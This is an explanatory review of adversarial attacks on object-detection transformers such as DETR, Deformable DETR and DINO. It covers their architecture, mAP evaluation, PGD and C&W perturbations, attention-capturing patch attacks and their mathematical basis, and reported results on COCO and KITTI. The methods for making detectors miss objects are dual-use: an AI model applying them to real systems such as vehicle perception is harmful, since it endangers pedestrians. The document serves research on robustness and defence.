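# Adversarial attacks on the attention of large object detection transformers

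## How detection transformers work and how they are attacked

Object detection means finding the objects in an image, drawing a box around each one and labelling it, for example as "person" or "bicycle". A detection transformer is a neural network that does this with attention, an operation in which each region of the image takes in information from other regions, in proportions the network computes for each image. Facebook's AI laboratory released the original detection transformer, DETR, in 2020. Its descendants now achieve the best results on the main detection benchmarks, according to *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026). Like other neural networks, these detectors can fail on deliberately altered images. A change too faint for a person to notice can make them miss objects, mislabel them or report objects that do not exist. Several attacks cause these failures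 by manipulating the attention.

*A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists autonomous vehicles, security surveillance and safety inspection as uses where such failures are dangerous. If a car's planning software relies on the detector's list of boxes, it cannot brake for a pedestrian the detector misses, unless another sensor detects the pedestrian. Even a slightly misplaced box may cause a robot arm to fail to grasp an object (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020, *TIDE*).

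### From photograph to labelled boxes

*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector called DETR. DETR first passes an image through a backbone, a conventional convolutional network that turns pixels into features. The backbone shrinks each side by a factor of 32, so a photograph 800 pixels high and 1,280 wide becomes a grid of 25 by 40 cells with 2,048 numbers in each. A further layer compresses those to 256 numbers per cell. DETR then unrolls the grid into a sequence of 1,000 vectors, called tokens, each representing one region of the photograph. Attention by itself takes no account of order, so the model adds a positional encoding, a fixed pattern of sine and cosine values that marks where in the image each token belongs.

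The tokens now enter the encoder, a stack of six layers whose central operation is self-attention. The formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer for machine translation:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Three learned matrices convert each token into a query, a key and a value. Loosely, the query describes what information is relevant to the token, the key describes what the token can be matched on, and the value holds the information it passes along. Stacking these vectors row by row gives $Q$, $K$ and $V$. The product $QK^{\top}$, where $K^{\top}$ is $K$ with its rows and columns swapped, contains the dot product of every query with every key. For this photograph, that makes a table of 1,000 by 1,000 scores. Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a query or key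 vector, keeps them moderate. "Attention Is All You Need" suggests that large scores could push the softmax into a range where its gradients almost vanish.

The divided scores are the attention logits. The softmax function turns each row of logits into attention weights by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the row's total. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights in each row sum to 1, so when one token's weight rises, the total weight of the others falls. Multiplying the weights by $V$ then gives each token a weighted average of all the values.

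DETR runs eight such operations, called heads, in parallel in every layer, each on vectors of length 32. It joins their outputs, multiplies them by another learned matrix and adds the result to the token's existing vector. Because this addition keeps the token's old content, corrupted attention does not by itself erase the backbone's features. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately.

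Carion and colleagues trained a version of the detector without encoder layers, and its detection score was 3.9 points lower overall and 6.0 points lower on objects that fill much of the image. This may be because the encoder seems to separate objects before the decoder begins. In their pictures of the last encoder layer, the attention from a point on one animal falls mostly on that animal and leaves out its neighbours.

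The decoder starts from 100 object queries, which are learned vectors that are the same for every photograph. Each collects evidence for one possible object. In each of the six decoder layers, the object queries first exchange information with each other, which helps prevent duplicate detections. Cross-attention then applies the same formula as before, but $Q$ comes from the object queries while $K$ and $V$ come from the encoder's output, so the table of weights has 100 rows and 1,000 columns. In trained models, these weights concentrate on the extremities of objects, such as heads and legs, which determine where the edges of the box go.

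A final network processes each object query separately. It outputs four numbers for a box (the centre coordinates, height and width, as fractions of the image) and a probability for each label, including "no object". If the street scene contains seven objects, about 93 of the 100 queries should return "no object". An attacker can therefore make a cyclist disappear from the detections, without erasing the cyclist from the picture, by making "no object" the most probable label for every query that might have reported a cyclist.

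Training has to decide which of the 100 predictions answers for which real object. DETR pads the list of real objects with "no object" entries until it has 100 items, then uses the Hungarian algorithm, a classical method for assignment problems, to find the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total cost. The cost of a pair falls as the predicted label and box come closer to the true ones. Once the pairing stands, the model minimises

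$$\text{loss}=-\sum_{\text{all } i}\log q_i+\sum_{\text{real } i}D(b_i,b'_i)$$

where $q_i$ is the probability that the partner of item $i$ gives to the item's true label, $b_i$ is the true box and $b'_i$ the partner's box. The function $D$ grows as the two boxes differ more in position, size and overlap. The first sum runs over all 100 items, the second only over the real objects, because a "no object" entry has no box. A second box on the same car finds no free partner and counts as an error, so the model learns to avoid duplicates.

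Older detectors lack this rule and need a clean-up step, non-maximum suppression, to delete overlapping boxes. Many also start from a large set of candidate boxes. The first attacks on detectors targeted these two parts. Such attacks are much less effective against detection transformers, which Jayasundara and colleagues attribute to the absence of both parts.

### Deformable attention and DINO

The number of attention weights grows with the square of the number of tokens. The 1,000 tokens in the example need a million weights per head and layer, and a grid twice as fine in both directions would need 16 million. DETR therefore uses a coarse grid, which makes it worse at detecting small objects. It also trains slowly, because an untrained model spreads its attention almost evenly over the image and takes a long time to learn to concentrate it.

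Zhu, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Deformable DETR*, replaced the full table with a handful of readings:

$$\text{DeformAttn}(z_q,p_q,x)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}W_m\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}A_{mqk}\,W'_m\,x(p_q+\Delta p_{mqk})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the feature map, $z_q$ the feature vector of query $q$, and $p_q$ its reference point, a position in the image. In the encoder, the reference point is the query's own location. Each of the $M$ heads reads the feature map at $K$ sampling points, and $\Delta p_{mqk}$ is the offset from the reference point to sampling point $k$ of head $m$. The weights $A_{mqk}$ sum to 1 over the $K$ points. The matrix $W'_m$ turns features into values, and $W_m$ combines the heads. Since a sampling point usually falls between grid cells, the model interpolates from the cells around it.

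By default, each of the eight heads reads four points on each feature map. With four feature maps of different resolution, a query makes 128 readings, regardless of image size. Deformable DETR reached a detection score of 43.8 after 50 passes through the training data, while DETR needed 500 passes to reach 42.0. On small objects, Deformable DETR scored 26.4, compared with 20.5 for DETR.

Dense attention computes weights by comparing queries with keys, so altering a region of the image can change its key and draw weight from queries across the image. Deformable attention computes both the offsets and the weights from the query's vector alone, without using keys. This matters to an attacker because a distant region can no longer raise its own weight directly. The one remaining dense component is the ordinary self-attention among the object queries.

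*DINO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) keeps deformable attention and improves the training. It also uses the most promising encoder outputs as starting boxes for the object queries, while the rest of each query stays a learned vector. With a large backbone called Swin-L, it scored 63.2 on the standard validation images, and many attack papers use it as a victim model. Encoder errors can affect the result in two ways, because the encoder's output determines both where the object queries start and what they read there.

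### Measuring detection and its failure

A predicted box must overlap the true box enough to count as correct. Intersection over union (IoU) measures this overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a third of its width has an IoU of 0.5, the usual minimum for a match.

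Mean average precision (mAP) builds a single score from these matches, and Bolya and colleagues set out the steps. A detection is a true positive if its label is right and its IoU exceeds the threshold. Each real object can match only one detection, and any others on it count as false positives. The evaluator then sorts all detections of one class by the model's confidence and works down the list. At each point on the list,

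$$\text{precision}=\frac{T}{T+F},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{T}{G}$$

where $T$ and $F$ count the true and false positives so far and $G$ is the number of real objects of that class. Precision is the share of detections that are right, and recall the share of real objects found. The area under the curve of precision against recall is the average precision, and averaging it over all classes gives mAP. The usual version today also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. Many papers write it as plain AP, on a scale from 0 to 100.

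Attack studies report adversarial mAP, which is mAP measured on attacked images, where a lower score means a stronger attack. Missed people, mislabelled people, displaced boxes and confident boxes around nothing all lower mAP, so a collapse in the score could come from any of these errors. Because mAP depends only on how detections are ranked by confidence, an attack that halved every confidence would leave it unchanged, even though a system that acts only on detections above a fixed confidence might then ignore most of what the model had found.

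Nearly all the scores come from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes that Lin, Maire and colleagues assembled with the help of crowd workers (*Microsoft COCO*, 2014). It has 328,000 images with 2.5 million labelled objects, an average of 7.7 per image, and the objects are often cluttered or partly hidden. The 2017 detection benchmark uses 80 categories, with 118,000 images for training and 5,000 for validation, and attackers mostly work on the validation images.

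COCO also splits the score by object size, so the word "large" can be confusing. In the table of COCO metrics in *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms*, an object is small if its area is below 32 × 32 pixels and large if it is above 96 × 96. In attack research, "large" describes the model instead. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) attacks twelve models, ranging from DETR, with about 40 million parameters, to EVA, a general-purpose vision model with more than a billion.

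### Changing the image

An adversarial perturbation is a change $\delta$ that an attacker adds to an image $x$ so that the model gets $x+\delta$ wrong. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classes this as an evasion attack, which alters the input to a trained model, whereas a poisoning attack interferes with training. According to Nguyen and colleagues, an attack can make a detector miss objects, report objects that aren't there, or put objects in the wrong category. Some attackers accept any wrong output.

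Without a limit on changes to the image, the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could paint it black. Most studies set a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change allowed to any single pixel value, commonly $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Digital images store red, green and blue as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, a change of at most about 3 per cent of the range. But the example photograph contains just over three million of these values, and the attacker may shift all of them at once, each in whichever direction does most harm. Researchers use this budget as a stand-in for what people can see because it is easy to compute with. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) called for better measures of perceived similarity.

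Their paper also made projected gradient descent (PGD) a standard way to find the perturbation. One step reads

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\text{sgn}\big(\nabla_{x}L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\right)$$

The loss $L$ measures how far the model's output is from the correct answer $y$, and $\theta$ is the model's weights, which stay fixed. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether a small increase or decrease in each pixel value would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only this direction, and the attacker moves each value that way by the step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}$ then brings the image back within the allowed set $\mathcal S$ of changes to the original. Training also uses gradients of the loss, but it adjusts the weights to reduce the loss while the images stay fixed.

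Yahn et al. and Jayasundara et al. both build on this loop. Jayasundara et al. run it for ten iterations with a step of 2/255, starting from random noise within the budget. Four steps in one direction move a pixel value from its original level to the limit, so ten steps allow the perturbation to change direction somewhat.

Mądry and colleagues tested how reliably PGD finds the worst case by restarting it 100,000 times from random points around individual test images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, and they conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better. However, their evidence came from classifiers of very small images. If a detection survives a ten-step attack on a detector with a far larger input, we can conclude only that this attack did not remove it.

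Patch attacks instead confine attackers to a small region of the image, often a rectangle, where they may choose any pixel values. The resulting adversarial patch is visible, but an attacker can print it and stick it on a real object, whereas a whole-image perturbation requires access to the digital image before it reaches the model. A patch also gives the attacker complete control over a few tokens, which makes it well suited to capturing attention.

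Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. PGD needs gradients, and computing them requires the model's architecture and weights, so the basic setting is the white-box attack, in which the attacker has full access to the victim model. NIST describes this as a very strong assumption and justifies it as a test against the worst-case adversary. An attacker without such access can compute the perturbation on a different model and hope that it also works on the victim. The success of this transfer attack has to be measured separately from white-box success. It depends on how much the two models have in common, so Nguyen and colleagues distinguish transfer between backbones, where the rest of the detector stays the same, from the harder transfer between different detection algorithms.

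Attacks also differ in whether the attacker knows about the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, using everything known about it. A filter may stop ordinary PGD but fail once the attacker includes the filter in the optimisation. Even claims to have run adaptive attacks deserve some caution. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose original evaluations had attempted adaptive attacks. They concluded that such attacks need careful tuning to each defence and cannot be automated.

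### What "attention perturbation" can mean

In these attacks, the attacker changes only the image and does not overwrite attention weights directly. NIST lists control of the test input and control of the model as separate capabilities, and these attacks need only the first, though a white-box attacker also reads the model's internals to compute gradients. Changing the pixels changes the tokens, which in turn changes the attention weights the model computes from them. Researchers use the language of attention for three different things in this setting.

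AFOG, an attack by Yahn and colleagues, multiplies a perturbation map $P$, pixel by pixel, with a second map $A$ that controls how the perturbation is distributed over the image, and adds the product to the photograph. $A$ starts at 1 everywhere, and the attack updates both maps from errors in the predicted boxes and labels, so that the perturbation grows stronger where it disrupts detection more. Yahn and colleagues call $A$ an attention map, by analogy with the transformer's mechanism, but "pixel weighting map" is more neutral because $A$ belongs to the attacker and has no counterpart inside the detector. AFOG also works on convolutional detectors, which it could hardly do if it depended on the victim's attention.

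An attention-targeting attack includes the detector's attention values in its objective. Jayasundara and colleagues do this with an ordinary 8/255 perturbation. Instead of using the detection loss, their PGD loop minimises the distance between the encoder's attention logits and a scrambled version of them. The gradient passes from those logits back through the backbone to the pixels. Other researchers pursue a similar aim by optimising a patch until tokens across the image give it most of their attention weight.

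The phrase can also mean only that a researcher attacked the detector by some method, plotted the attention before and after, and found that it had changed. For example, Jayasundara and colleagues note that the encoder's self-attention reportedly collapses under AFOG, although AFOG's loss contains no attention term. Such a plot alone is weak evidence that the change in attention caused the detections to fail. Any perturbation strong enough to ruin the backbone's features will also alter the queries and keys that the encoder computes from them, so the attention would look different even if the detections had failed for another reason.

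## Mathematical analysis of why attention can be misdirected

A small change to an image alters the output of an attention layer by changing both the values that tokens pass to each other and the attention weights. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues compared these two effects in *Give Me Your Attention* (2022). They found that ordinary gradient attacks work mostly through the values and make little use of the weights, even though a single altered token can sometimes take most of the attention in an image. Their analysis covers dense attention, as in the original DETR.

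### The gradient's two paths

In a single attention head, the output at token $i$ is $o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$, where $a_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ and $v_j$ is the value of token $j$. By the product rule, a small change to the image changes this output by

$$do_i=\underbrace{\sum_j a_{ij}\,dv_j}_{\text{value path}}+\underbrace{\sum_j v_j\,da_{ij}}_{\text{weight path}}$$

The value path measures the change in the information itself with the weights fixed, while the weight path measures the shift of attention from some tokens to others with the values fixed.

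Lovisotto and colleagues computed the ratio of the weight path to the value path for a natural photograph and took the median over all tokens and heads. They tested DETR and two families of image classifiers, ViTs and DeiTs, which cut a picture into square patches and treat each patch as a token. In the first six layers of the classifiers, the median ratio was between 0.027 and 0.066, so the weight path was typically about 20 times smaller than the value path. DETR's inner encoder layers had similar ratios, but the ratio was 0.19 in its first layer and 0.11 in its last. The pattern held in averages over 100 images, although the ratio rose to nearly one half in the final layers of the two smallest ViTs.

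This imbalance affects projected gradient descent (PGD) through the sign of the gradient, which is all that PGD keeps for each pixel value. A gradient that was small everywhere would not slow PGD down, but the sign depends on the sum of both paths. If the gradient through the weight path points towards brightening a pixel, and the gradient through the value path is 20 times larger and points towards darkening it, PGD darkens it. The attack therefore behaves almost as if the attention weights were constants, although it can still disturb them, mostly by accident.

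### Softmax saturation

The weight path is weak largely because of the softmax function. If $b_j$ is the attention logit of key $j$ and $a_j$ the resulting weight, then

$$\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial b_j}=a_j(1-a_j),\qquad \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial b_k}=-a_ja_k\quad(k\neq j)$$

When the softmax is saturated, meaning that one key has nearly all the weight, these derivatives are all close to zero.

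Suppose a query has logits of 10, 1, 0 and 0 for four keys. The first key's weight is 0.9998, and the derivative of that weight with respect to its own logit is about 0.0002. Now suppose that the attacker controls the last key and raises its logit while the other three stay the same:

| Logit of last key | Weight of first key | Weight of last key | Derivative of last key's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
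| 0 | 0.9998 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.10 |

A linear estimate from the initial derivative gives the last key a weight of roughly 0.0005 after its logit increases by 12, but the actual weight is 0.88. Almost all of the gain comes after the logit passes 8, and the initial gradient gives no indication of it.

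Saturation is not the only cause of weak gradients. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, proved that the strongest response of the softmax to a small change in its logits is at most

$$s=a_{(1)}\left(1-a_{(1)}+a_{(2)}\right)$$

where $a_{(1)}$ and $a_{(2)}$ are the two largest weights. This bound peaks at one half, when two keys share all the attention equally. It nearly vanishes when one key takes everything, but it is also small when attention spreads evenly over many keys. With 1,000 tokens of equal weight, $s$ is only 0.001. A query that looks everywhere at once can therefore give an attacker as little gradient to work with as one that looks at a single spot.

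### Why attackers write objectives on logits

Lovisotto and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the softmax out of the objective. Their attack, Attention-Fool, picks the key $i^\star$ of a token under the adversarial patch and maximises its average logit over all $n$ queries:

$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}b_{ji^\star}$$

The derivative of $L$ with respect to each of these logits is $1/n$, however saturated the softmax is. In the example above, the attacker's gradient for raising the last logit would be the same whether that logit is 0 or 10.

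An objective defined on the attention weights rather than the logits would push hardest on queries that already give the target a moderate share of their attention. It would barely affect queries that give the target almost none, which are the ones the attacker most needs to change. Patch-Fool, a concurrent attack on image classifiers, uses such an objective. Jayasundara and colleagues also chose logits for their whole-image attack, and their experiments supported that choice.

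Adding the same number to every logit in a row leaves the attention weights unchanged, so an attack can raise the target's logit without effect if the others rise equally. Attention-Fool also keeps raising the target's logit for queries that already attend mostly to the target. A high value of $L$ therefore does not guarantee that attention has moved, and the attacker still has to check the weights or, better, the detections.

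The logits of a transformer's heads can differ widely in scale, so Lovisotto and colleagues rescale each head's queries and keys to an average length of 1 before computing $L$. To combine heads and layers, they generally use a smooth maximum, $\log\sum_h e^{L_h}$, whose gradient is largest for the heads where the attack is already most effective. They preferred this to a plain average, which may favour slight changes in many heads over complete success in a few.

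### When one token can capture the others

A better objective only helps if one token can attract most queries. To find out when this happens, Lovisotto and colleagues built an artificial attention head. They drew each of a token's $d$ features from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. The query matrix was $-w$ times the identity and the key matrix was $w$ times the identity, so each token's query pointed in the opposite direction to its key.

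The attacker in this model may change each feature of one token by at most $\varepsilon$. The attack succeeds if more than 95 per cent of the queries give that token's key a weight of at least 0.99. This is a demanding target. If 999 other keys had equal logits, the altered token's logit would have to exceed theirs by $\ln(99\times 999)$, or about 11.5.

For positive $\mu$, a strong attack is to subtract $\varepsilon$ from every feature of the altered token. Working through the set-up, the logit that the query of another token $j$ gives to the altered key rises by

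$$\Delta b_j=\frac{w^2\varepsilon}{\sqrt d}\sum_{c=1}^{d}x_{jc}=w^2\varepsilon\left(\mu\sqrt d+z_j\right)$$

where $x_{jc}$ is feature $c$ of token $j$ and $z_j$ is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The term $\mu\sqrt d$ is a gain that all queries share, while $z_j$ differs from query to query.

Lovisotto and colleagues tried dimensions from 4 to 128 and means of 0.5, 1 and 5, and searched for the smallest $\varepsilon$ that worked. They found three conditions that make the attack easier, and the formula helps to explain each of them:

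- **Uncentred inputs.** If $\mu$ is 0, only the noise remains, so the same change attracts about half of the queries and repels the other half. With $\mu=1$ and $d=64$, the shared gain is eight times the typical size of the noise, and practically every query moves towards the altered key.
- **High dimension.** The shared gain grows with $\sqrt d$, because many small changes add up. The random spread among the logits of the other keys does not grow with $d$, so the altered key finds it easier to overtake them.
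- **Large projection weights.** A larger $w$ multiplies every logit by $w^2$. This doesn't change which key ranks first, but it widens the gaps between them, and the softmax then turns a narrow lead into nearly all of the weight.

The role of the mean also has a geometric explanation. In each feature, the queries cluster around $-w\mu$ and the keys around $w\mu$, both with a standard deviation of $w$. The cluster centres are $2\mu$ standard deviations apart, which is one standard deviation for $\mu=0.5$ and ten for $\mu=5$. When the clusters are far apart, all the queries lie in roughly the same direction from any key, so moving a key in that direction makes it more similar to all of them. When the clusters overlap, moving a key towards some queries moves it away from others.

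The model makes the attack easy because its queries and keys are designed to oppose each other and the attacker can edit a token directly. An attacker on DETR can only change pixels and must rely on the backbone to carry the change into the token. However, the model's conditions are realistic. Vision transformers usually have many dimensions per head, and their normalisation layers add learned shifts that leave the inputs uncentred. Many implementations also add separate biases to queries and keys, which has a similar effect.

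Lovisotto and colleagues measured the largest singular value of $W_QW_K^\top$, the product of the query and key projection matrices, in a DETR encoder with random weights and in a trained one. This value is the largest factor by which the product can stretch any vector. The table below shows their results alongside the path ratios described earlier.

| Encoder layer | Largest singular value, random | Largest singular value, trained | Weight path ÷ value path |
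|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.27 | 7.93 | 0.188 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 10.61 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 15.35 | 0.034 |
| 4 | 1.27 | 45.26 | 0.058 |
| 5 | 1.28 | 49.82 | 0.074 |
| 6 | 1.26 | 29.30 | 0.112 |

Training raised the value about sixfold in the first layer and 39-fold in the fifth. The value reached 175 in the first layer of DeiT-B, an image classifier. Trained detectors therefore seem to operate at values where the artificial head was easy to fool.

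The largest singular value is only an upper bound. An attacker reaches it only by pushing a key in the direction that the matrix stretches most, which may be hard to do by changing pixels. It also doesn't account for the size of the tokens. In the trained DETR, this value is smallest in the first layer, yet Lovisotto and colleagues targeted that layer because they suspected that large activations from the backbone make it especially brittle.

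### The Lipschitz theorem

A more general result concerns how fast the output of attention can change. A function $f$ is Lipschitz continuous if there is a constant $K$ such that

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\|\le K\|x-y\|\quad\text{for all inputs }x\text{ and }y$$

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest $K$ such that changing the input by any distance changes the output by at most $K$ times that distance. If it is small, a small change to the input cannot have a large effect on the output. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that ordinary dot-product attention has no such constant when its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

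The proof is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. The weights of token $i$ are then the softmax of $a\,x_ix_j$ over all $j$, where $a$ is a nonzero constant. If $x_i=0$, all of these logits are 0, and the token spreads its attention evenly over all $N$ tokens. Differentiating its output with respect to $x_i$ at this point gives

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i}=a\,\text{Var}(x_1,\dots,x_N)+\frac1N$$

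The derivative is unbounded because the variance of the tokens is unbounded. For example, if three tokens have values 0, 100 and −100, and $a=1$, the first token's output is 0, the average of the three. Moving that token from 0 to 0.1 changes its logits to about 0, 10 and −10, so nearly all of its attention goes to the second token and its output jumps to almost 100.

Attention can be misdirected because each logit is a product of two tokens, so a small change in one token changes the logit more when the other is large. The softmax does not amplify this change, since Yudin and colleagues' bound implies that the weights never move more than half as far as the logits.

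The theorem is less alarming for a trained DETR, whose tokens can't grow without limit because pixel values have a fixed range and the backbone is a continuous function. Kim and colleagues point out that attention is Lipschitz continuous on a bounded set of inputs, although its constant may be very large. A review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), likewise describes dot-product attention as locally Lipschitz, with bounds that grow with the size of the inputs and the number of tokens.

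Whether a network is Lipschitz continuous is also a poor guide to whether it is vulnerable. Standard convolutional networks are Lipschitz continuous, because they combine linear maps with simple nonlinear functions, yet attackers can still fool them. Jayasundara and colleagues cite the theorem as a motivation for attacking attention, but they caution that it bounds a worst-case rate rather than the effect of any specific perturbation. For a real photograph, the theorem doesn't show how sensitive the attention is near that image, whether a change within the pixel budget can produce the harmful change in the tokens, or whether the rest of the network would turn the corrupted output into a missed object.

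Local bounds come closer to the first of these. Yudin and colleagues showed that the local constant of one head is at most

$$\|W_V\|\left(\|P\|+\frac{2}{\sqrt d}\,\|X\|^2\,\|W_QW_K^\top\|\,s_{\max}\right)$$

where $W_V$ is the value matrix, $P$ the matrix of attention weights, $X$ the matrix of tokens and $s_{\max}$ the strongest softmax response of any query. The term with $P$ comes from the value path and the other from the weight path. The weight path thus has a high ceiling when the tokens are large, the query and key matrices stretch strongly and the softmax is not saturated. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, this bound was tighter than earlier ones for a large ViT with 196 tokens.

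Yudin and colleagues see concentrated attention as stabilising because it shrinks $s_{\max}$, while Lovisotto and colleagues see it as hiding a weakness from gradient attacks. The two views are compatible because a local bound holds only in a small neighbourhood of the input. In the four-key example, the initial softmax response is below 0.0004, yet a large enough change in one logit moves 88 per cent of the attention. Robustness depends on whether the pixel budget allows a change of that size, which can't be determined from the derivative at the original image.

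*How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) studies how the Lipschitz constant of self-attention depends on the number of tokens $n$. If the tokens have bounded length, the constant grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt n$. In most of the paper's tests on the language models BERT and GPT-2, it grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$ on real text, but inputs constructed to be difficult reached the $\sqrt n$ rate. At 1,000 tokens, $n^{1/4}$ is about 5.6 and $\sqrt n$ is about 32. This gap suggests that typical inputs are a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve, though experiments on text can't tell us how large the gap is for images.

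The analysis also shows why captured attention is dangerous even after the attention weights have stopped changing. When the softmax is fully saturated, each query copies the value of a single token, and gradients flow only through the values. If all 1,000 queries copy the same token, a change to its value appears in all 1,000 outputs, and the L2 norm of the total change is $\sqrt{1000}$ times as large as it would be if each query copied a different token. An attacker who has drawn the attention to one token can then use ordinary gradients on its value to disturb the outputs for the whole image.

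### Why the argument fails for deformable attention

One key can capture many queries only if the attention mechanism compares every query with that key, and changing the key changes the result. Zhu and colleagues' deformable attention meets neither requirement, because it computes both the sampling offsets and the weights from the query's own features. Within one layer, the derivative of a query's weights with respect to a distant token is therefore exactly zero, so defining the attack objective on the logits does not help.

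Alam, Alouani and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches*, give two reasons why the dense-attention attack fails against deformable attention. No location is read by every query, and the locations a query reads depend on its features, without a consistent pattern that one key could exploit. In their test, an attack based mainly on Attention-Fool did little damage to Deformable DETR, even with 48×48-pixel patches in a 768×768-pixel image.

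To misdirect deformable attention, the attacker must steer its sampling points. Alam and colleagues minimise the squared distance between the sampling points and a chosen target, and add a term that raises the logits of those points. The detection loss alone guides the points poorly because deformable attention interpolates between the grid cells around each one. The gradient with respect to a point's position therefore depends only on those cells and carries no information about a target on the other side of the image. The distance objective provides a gradient towards the target from any position.

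The offsets also have no softmax and no fixed limit, so they can't saturate as attention weights do. A patch can influence them through any token whose features it changes, including neighbouring tokens whose receptive fields in the backbone overlap the patch. The altered features then affect other tokens, whose offsets can change in the next layer. Whole-image perturbations can do this more easily because they can alter the features of every query directly. Lovisotto and colleagues expected other kinds of attention to be less affected by the weakness they found. This seems right for capture by a single key, but it does not make deformable attention robust in general.

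## Experiments with whole-image perturbations guided by detection errors

An attacker can use the gradient of the detection error to perturb an image's pixels without targeting attention. This gradient flows mostly through the value path, so changes to the attention weights are largely a side effect. These attacks still remove most of a detector's accuracy, which makes them the baseline for any attack that deliberately targets attention.

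### Standard attacks on DETR

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024; journal version 2026), Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu adapted three attacks on image classifiers to DETR. They attacked four versions of the model, two with a 50-layer backbone (R50) and two with a 101-layer backbone (R101). One model in each pair has a modified last backbone stage, called DC5, which gives the encoder a finer grid of tokens. They tested the attacks on COCO's validation set and on 1,871 street scenes from KITTI, a driving dataset on which they retrained the detectors.

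The first attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), is PGD with a single step. The second is PGD itself, with ten steps and a limit of 10/255. The third, C&W, takes its name from Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner and has no fixed limit. Over 200 steps, it searches for the image $x'$ that minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\,f(x')$$

The first term is the squared distance from the original image, and $f$ falls as a wrong label's logit overtakes the right label's. A larger $c$ puts more weight on producing wrong labels and less on keeping the perturbation faint. All three attacks use only the label part of DETR's loss, so none is designed to move a box.

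Nazeri and colleagues also designed an attack specifically for DETR. During training, DETR makes a prediction after every decoder layer, and the attack uses the losses from all of these predictions. This could help because each layer refines the same object queries, so an early error can carry through to later layers. The attack starts with one small step that raises the label errors, then runs 200 C&W-type steps with extra terms that reward misplaced boxes and poor overlap.

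The table gives the average precision of two of the four models, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Attack | COCO, R50 | COCO, R101-DC5 | KITTI, R50 | KITTI, R101-DC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0 | 44.9 | 37.8 | 38.3 |
| FGSM, step 0.05 | 29.3 | 32.2 | 16.2 | 17.7 |
| PGD, step 0.03 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| PGD, step 0.1 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| C&W, $c=5$ | 8.7 | 8.7 | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| Decoder-loss attack | 8.4 | 3.4 | 7.5 | 6.5 |

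Taking repeated steps matters more than allowing larger pixel changes. FGSM with a step of 0.1 changes pixel values by up to 2.5 times PGD's limit, yet it left DETR-R50 at 18.8.

Nazeri and colleagues use $\varepsilon$ for PGD's step size, so their two PGD rows share the same limit of 10 levels out of 255. A step of 0.1 is about 25 levels, enough to move a pixel value from one end of the allowed range past the other. After projection, almost every value sits at one end of that range, and the attacker only chooses which. This crude search was more effective than the smaller step on all four models and both datasets, so PGD with the smaller step did not find the worst perturbations within the limit.

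The decoder-loss attack was the strongest on both DC5 models on COCO, but on KITTI it was weaker than PGD and the strongest C&W setting on all four models. Nazeri and colleagues chose the weights of its loss terms by grid search, which may suit COCO better. They describe its perturbations as less visible than PGD's, but support this with example pictures rather than measured distances. The distance term in the loss also doesn't penalise the change made in the initial step.

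Attacking the label loss alone is enough to ruin DETR's detections, partly because "no object" is one of its labels. YOLO, a family of fast convolutional detectors, has a separate objectness output that estimates whether a box contains an object. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2022) compared attacks on the different parts of YOLO's loss, using traffic images on which the clean mAP was 66.1. Ten-step PGD on the objectness loss lowered the mAP by about 47 points, while attacks on the box or label loss lowered it by less than four. DETR's label loss covers both objectness and classification, so an attacker who raises it can make the detector miss objects as well as mislabel them.

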